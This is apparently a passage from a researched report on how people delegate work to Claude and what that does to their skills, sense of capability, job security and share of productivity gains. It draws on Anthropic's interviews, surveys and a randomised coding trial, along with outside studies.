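How much of their work users can hand over depends on the tool. When people write a blog post or article in an ordinary chat or in Cowork, the typical conversation takes 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the typical session that produces one has a single instruction from the user. Anthropic found similar differences for most kinds of output, even when comparing sessions on the same model. These figures measure delegation, though, and someone who gives one instruction may still spend an hour rewriting the article.

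People stay more involved in better-paid work. Users took about one and a half times as many turns in conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as in those from the worst-paid third, and Claude produced more per turn. This is consistent with professionals working through hard problems with Claude, but it could also mean that hard problems take more attempts to get right.

Researchers at Stanford studied a similar question with Anthropic's data from April and May 2026. In over half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. People usually adapted what Claude produced before using it, but they varied in how much of it they understood.

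## Skills, job security and who keeps the gains

People who use Claude's work without fully understanding it may get more done but become worse at their jobs. That would be a poor result for anyone who wants professional excellence, and it could make them easier to replace. Even if they stay good at their jobs, their employers may fill the time AI saves with more work.

### Learning and skill loss in the interviews

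In Anthropic's interviews, 33% of people mentioned learning as a benefit of AI, and nine in ten of them spoke from experience. About half as many (17%) mentioned losing skills to AI, which Anthropic calls "cognitive atrophy", and a little under half of them had seen it firsthand. That makes about 24,000 people who had seen AI help with learning and about 6,400 who had seen it weaken skills.

An entrepreneur in Germany said they had "probably learned more in half a year" than a university degree could have taught them. A heavy AI user in the United States was thinking less than before and had trouble putting ideas into words. The Israeli lawyer who used AI to review contracts asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" The lawyer didn't mention misreading a contract, so the ability may not have declined.

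People probably notice learning more easily than skill loss. Someone who can no longer draft a letter without AI, for example, finds out only when they try to. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, cites 2024 work by Joyner and colleagues suggesting that people may not notice when AI erodes their skills. The interviews may therefore understate skill loss.

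Teachers were the most likely to report skill loss (24%), followed by academics (19%), and Anthropic presumes they were describing their students rather than themselves. Students came next, with 16% noticing signs of skill loss, though more than half had learned something with AI. One person in South Korea got excellent grades by memorising AI's answers and felt ashamed of it.

Among tradespeople, 45% had learned with AI and only 4% had seen skill loss. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, because students under pressure are more tempted to use it as a shortcut. That may be right, but tradespeople are also less likely to lose skills because a chatbot can't do their manual work. A heating engineer still has to fit boilers, and so keeps practising that skill.

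### Learning to code with and without AI

The best evidence that AI can get in the way of mastery is a randomised trial in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026). Anthropic recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used the programming language Python at least once a week for over a year. All had some experience with AI coding tools, but none knew Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for writing programs that get on with other tasks while they wait for one to finish.

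After a ten-minute warm-up, the engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. They had a description of the problem, some starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. One group also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. The other group did not. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but Anthropic had encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

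The quiz focused on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts, because programmers need these skills to check what AI has written. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, though Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. The gap was widest on questions about bugs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance.

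People who coded by hand ran into more errors, including errors with Trio itself, and had to work out how to fix them. Anthropic thinks this is probably how they got better at debugging.

Within the AI group, the results varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
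| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix their bugs | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Only the two people in the first row clearly beat the average of those who had no AI. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as those without AI and finished slightly faster. So using AI didn't always harm learning in this trial, but it seldom improved it. The groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers, or more curious about Trio, and Anthropic doesn't claim that their approach caused their scores.

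People who want professional excellence presumably already know how to do their routine tasks. The healthcare worker with the text messages, for example, had nothing new to learn from more documentation. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people are skilled at but make it harder for them to learn new skills. That would be fairly good news for this group.

But mastering a profession also involves learning new things. People who report a scope gain, the most common kind of gain in the interviews, are in much the same position as the engineers who had never used Trio, because they can produce something that works before they understand why it works.

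The trial has limits. The engineers took the quiz straight after the task, so it didn't measure what they would have remembered a month later, and they had no need to remember Trio after the session. They used a chat assistant rather than an agent that does the whole job. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied agents and reached a similar conclusion, that they improve productivity but harm understanding.

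Part of the reason may be that people see less need to question work that looks finished. In its *AI fluency index*, Anthropic found that when Claude produced something like an app or a document, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. These differences are modest, but they mean less scrutiny of finished documents, which are what people are most likely to send to someone else.

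AI models could do more to help people build skills. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, with another model as the judge. Learning and skill development was the models' weakest area. They did what experts considered helpful in 45.9% of those evaluations, compared with 68.7% overall, and avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3%, compared with 53.1% overall. Claude and ChatGPT both have learning modes meant to build understanding, but people have to switch them on, and someone with a deadline may not.

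### Six months of feeling slightly less capable

For its wellbeing study, published on 2 December 2026, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. Part of the survey covered how capable people felt, including whether they were building new skills and were confident in the quality of their work.

Among the people who answered both times, the average capability score fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, equivalent to 9 people in 100 each rating themselves one point lower. The scores for life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships did not change significantly. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary in Chinese, reports that the largest drop within the capability score (0.12 points) was on whether people were building new skills and knowledge. Anthropic thinks people may have felt that they were still improving, but more slowly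 than before.

The fall was 0.27 points among 18- to 24-year-olds, three times the overall fall. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) attributes the 0.27 to the single question about new skills, but that ratio fits the capability score much better. The article also reports that the score fell among people aged 25 to 34, was roughly stable among those aged 35 to 54, and rose slightly among those aged 55 and over.

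Anthropic also had 535 participants describe in interviews how their skills had changed. They could name several skills, and many did:

| What had happened to at least one skill | Share of the 535 people |
|---|---|
| Gained or improved it | 80% |
| Handed it over to AI | 29% |
| No change | 19% |
| Lost some of it | 15% |

These answers look encouraging for people who want professional excellence, because they partly hope to hand skills over to AI. People mostly handed over writing code, searching for information, drafting and editing. They said they had become better at learning quickly, analysing problems and making judgements, which sounds much like the higher-value work in Anthropic's definition.

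The losses are less reassuring, because they include skills that few people would call routine. Coding by hand was the most common loss people described, at 19%, but independent thinking was close behind at 16%, and close reading and memory were also on the list. The numbers are small. Losses made up 9% of the 1,221 skill changes, or about 110, and fewer than 20 of those were losses of independent thinking.

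Of the 125 times people mentioned writing code line by line, 31% were about gaining the skill, 32% about handing it over and 17% about losing it. Anthropic guesses that beginners were getting into programming through AI while experienced programmers were giving up line-by-line coding, in some cases for more valuable work.

It is also unclear how many of the new skills are the person's own. Anthropic judged that 69% of the new skills people described depended on AI, compared with 39% of the improvements to skills they already had. Someone who can build an app only with Claude has gained a useful ability but hasn't mastered programming. People who had handed over or lost a skill did not rate themselves as significantly less capable overall. Anthropic suggests this may be because they had started to count what AI can do as something they can do.

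### Did AI cause the decline?

It isn't possible to tell from this study whether using Claude caused the fall in scores, because Anthropic had no comparison group of people who don't use it. Their scores might have fallen just as much between March and September. Many young people start university or a new job in September, which can make them feel less capable. Anthropic also didn't test anyone's skills. People who feel less capable may have lost ability, may have moved on to harder work, or may be comparing themselves with a better version of Claude than the one they used in March.

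Usage records give little support to the idea that using Claude more made people feel worse. 凤凰网 reports that people whose use increased over the six months felt, if anything, slightly more capable. AI could still be a cause, because how people use it may matter more than how much, as seemed to be the case in the coding trial.

The results also warrant caution because only 28% of the March participants answered in September, as Faisal reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), and people who felt their skills slipping may have been more or less inclined to reply. Anthropic also compared four scores, and unless it corrected for this, chance alone could produce at least one statistically significant change up to a fifth of the time. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy" to use questions validated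 by earlier research instead of ones Anthropic wrote.

The age difference is harder to dismiss because it also appeared in the interviews. A quarter of 18- to 24-year-olds said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

### Why beginners have more to lose

Experienced professionals learned their trade before AI could do it for them, so they are better able to judge its work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed a little over 100 developers. About half of those with at least eight years of experience thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, compared with about one in ten of those with less experience. Developers who read the code carefully also ran into fewer hidden bugs after accepting it. When asked who benefits most from AI, 38.8% of respondents named senior developers and 19.8% named juniors.

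*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes a possible "skill pipeline problem". If companies hire fewer juniors because AI does junior work, and the juniors they do hire learn less because they use AI, there will eventually be too few seniors. The shortage would take years to appear, because a junior whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 at the earliest. By then, AI may be able to do that work too.

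Two other surveys of developers give different impressions of how AI has changed the job. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. The most common answer was doing familiar work faster (45%), but 36.9% described work they previously couldn't do, and many said they had learned new skills.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found less positive results. When they worked with AI, developers reported less deep focus, less control over the design of their code, less learning of new programming languages and more switching between tasks. They reported little change in how often they repeated the same type of task or solved hard problems on their own. Professional excellence would roughly mean less repetition and more hard problems. But developers who solved a hard problem with AI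 may not have counted it as solving it on their own, so the survey could have missed some of the more interesting work.

### Who fears for their job

About a fifth of the people interviewed in December 2025 were worried about AI and jobs, and this worry predicted their overall attitude to AI better than any other concern. A few had already been affected, including a technical support specialist in the United States who lost a job in May because the company wanted to replace them with an AI system, and a writer who lost one in the same way.

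In its follow-up on economics, Anthropic compared these fears with observed exposure, its measure of the share of an occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. It counted someone as feeling threatened if they said AI was already replacing their role or would do so soon. The share who felt threatened was 1.3 percentage points higher for every additional 10 points of exposure. People in the most exposed quarter raised the worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

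Software engineers, for example, were more worried about losing their jobs than elementary school teachers were. One engineer was "pretty much 24/7 concerned" about it. This suggests that people's fears are sensible, in that they are greater where AI is in use, but it doesn't show that the job losses will happen. Programmers use AI all day and read more about it than most people, and either could make them anxious.

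Early-career workers were much more likely than senior ones to feel threatened. They may have good reason, since Anthropic had earlier found tentative signs that US companies were hiring fewer young workers and recent graduates.

Except among people AI had slowed down, the more AI had sped up someone's work, the more threatened they felt. This is the most uncomfortable result for people who want professional excellence. Anthropic had Claude rate how much AI had sped up or slowed down each person's work, then compared the ratings with how threatened they felt. The relationship was U-shaped because some of the people AI had slowed down also felt threatened, among them artists and writers who found it too rigid to help with their own work but expected it to take their customers anyway.

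If AI does half of somebody's job, they may get to spend the time saved on harder problems, or their employer may decide that one person can now do the work of two. The worker usually doesn't get to choose which of these happens.

In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), 10% of respondents to the Economic Index Survey thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year. This is slightly below the normal yearly rate of job loss in the United States, though most respondents had stable office jobs, which people lose less often than average. Of those who expected to lose their jobs, 38% (roughly 4% of all respondents) blamed AI.

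People were more pessimistic about their colleagues, especially juniors. Over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year. These forecasts are probably too pessimistic, but they matter because some of the people making them decide whether to hire juniors.

People with at least 15 years in work also estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. They often said AI lacked judgement and knowledge of the situation, or couldn't build trust and manage people. Senior work may be harder to automate, or senior people may have a higher opinion of their own work. But they expected AI to improve as much over the next year as everyone else did.

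### Who keeps the gains

In about a quarter of the December interviews, people indicated who benefited from their higher productivity. Most said they did, through faster work, a wider range of tasks or free time. But 10% of the people in this group, or about 2,000, said that employers or clients were demanding more work and getting it. That is probably an undercount, since the interviewer had no set question on the subject.

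Among senior professionals, 80% said they benefited personally, compared with 60% of early-career workers. A senior person who finishes early can often decide what to do next, while a junior person may just be given the next task. Anthropic warns that people with personal accounts may have been unusually likely to see the benefits as their own.

The gap between employees and people who work for themselves was even wider for economic gains. Anthropic found that 47% of independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and small business owners, had seen real economic gains from AI, compared with 14% of employees of institutions. The employees who did best were those with a side project, 58% of whom reported gains, which suggests that the money came mostly from the side project rather than their main job.

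Part of this gap comes from what Anthropic was measuring. Launching an app or a business counts as an economic gain, and self-employed people do that more often. The measure wouldn't count the benefit to an employee whose work has become more interesting or who now leaves at five. Still, an employee's salary doesn't rise when a report takes an hour instead of a day, whereas a business owner who charges by the report can sell more of them. Professional excellence may therefore make employees happier at work without raising their pay.

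Self-employed people don't always keep the gains, either. Among freelance creatives, 23% had benefited economically from AI and 17% had experienced insecurity because of it, the closest balance of any group. AI helps them with their work but also competes with them for it, as the visual-effects artist found.

The gains may also grow more unequal over time. Anthropic pointed out in its March 2026 report that if people get better at using AI through practice, those who started early will benefit more and more. Its early users are concentrated in rich countries and a fairly small set of occupations.

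### Why heavy delegators are so optimistic

In the Economic Index Survey, the people who handed the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their work. Anthropic calculated what share of each person's Claude sessions was automation. The higher this share, the more likely people were to expect AI to improve their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, contact with other people and sense of meaning at work over the next year. The difference was largest for pay and for finding a new job.

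Most respondents also thought AI was good for their skills: 68% said they learned more with it, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. Heavy delegators were more likely than others to say their skills had gained value and about equally likely to say they learned more. Anthropic takes this as a sign that delegation was not reducing learning, though it acknowledges that the answers were self-reported and that skills can erode even as they become more valuable. For example, a programmer who directs five AI agents may earn more than ever but be unable to pass a traditional coding test.

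The optimism may also result from selection, meaning that the people who delegate a lot were different from the start. Suppose 80 of 100 enthusiasts delegate heavily, compared with 20 of 100 sceptics. Suppose also that 70% of enthusiasts and 30% of sceptics expect AI to raise their pay, however much they delegate. Then 62% of the heavy delegators (56 enthusiasts and 6 sceptics) will expect higher pay, compared with 38% of the light delegators. This 24-point gap appears even though delegation has no effect on anyone's expectations in the example.

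Anthropic tried to check for this by adjusting for how long people had used Claude.ai, on the theory that early adopters are more enthusiastic. The results barely changed. That is some evidence against the concern, but length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm, since some people signed up early because their job required it and some who joined recently are already enthusiastic.

The survey may also be missing people who had a bad experience. Someone who handed over too much, got poor results and gave up on Claude would not have had the five sessions Anthropic required. Someone who lost their job to AI and cancelled their subscription might not have had them either. The heavy delegators left in the survey would then be the ones for whom things had gone well.

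Selection could also hide real harm to learning. If enthusiasts are quicker to say that AI teaches them things, heavy delegators should report more learning than others even if delegation has no effect. In the survey they reported about the same amount, so delegation might be reducing what they learn by just enough to offset the effect of enthusiasm on their answers.

The optimism is also hard to reconcile with the December interviews, in which the people whose work had sped up the most felt the most threatened. But the two results measure different things. People can delegate a lot without believing that their work has become much faster, and they can expect better pay if they keep their jobs while fearing that they will lose them. Heavy delegators may also include many founders, who have no boss to replace them.

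Similarly, the December 2026 study found that people who felt more capable tended to use Claude more for work and to delegate tasks to it instead of working on them with it. Anthropic suggests that either confident people take on harder projects with AI, or AI lets people take on bigger projects, which makes them confident. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning people to delegate more or less for several months, then testing what they can do without AI.
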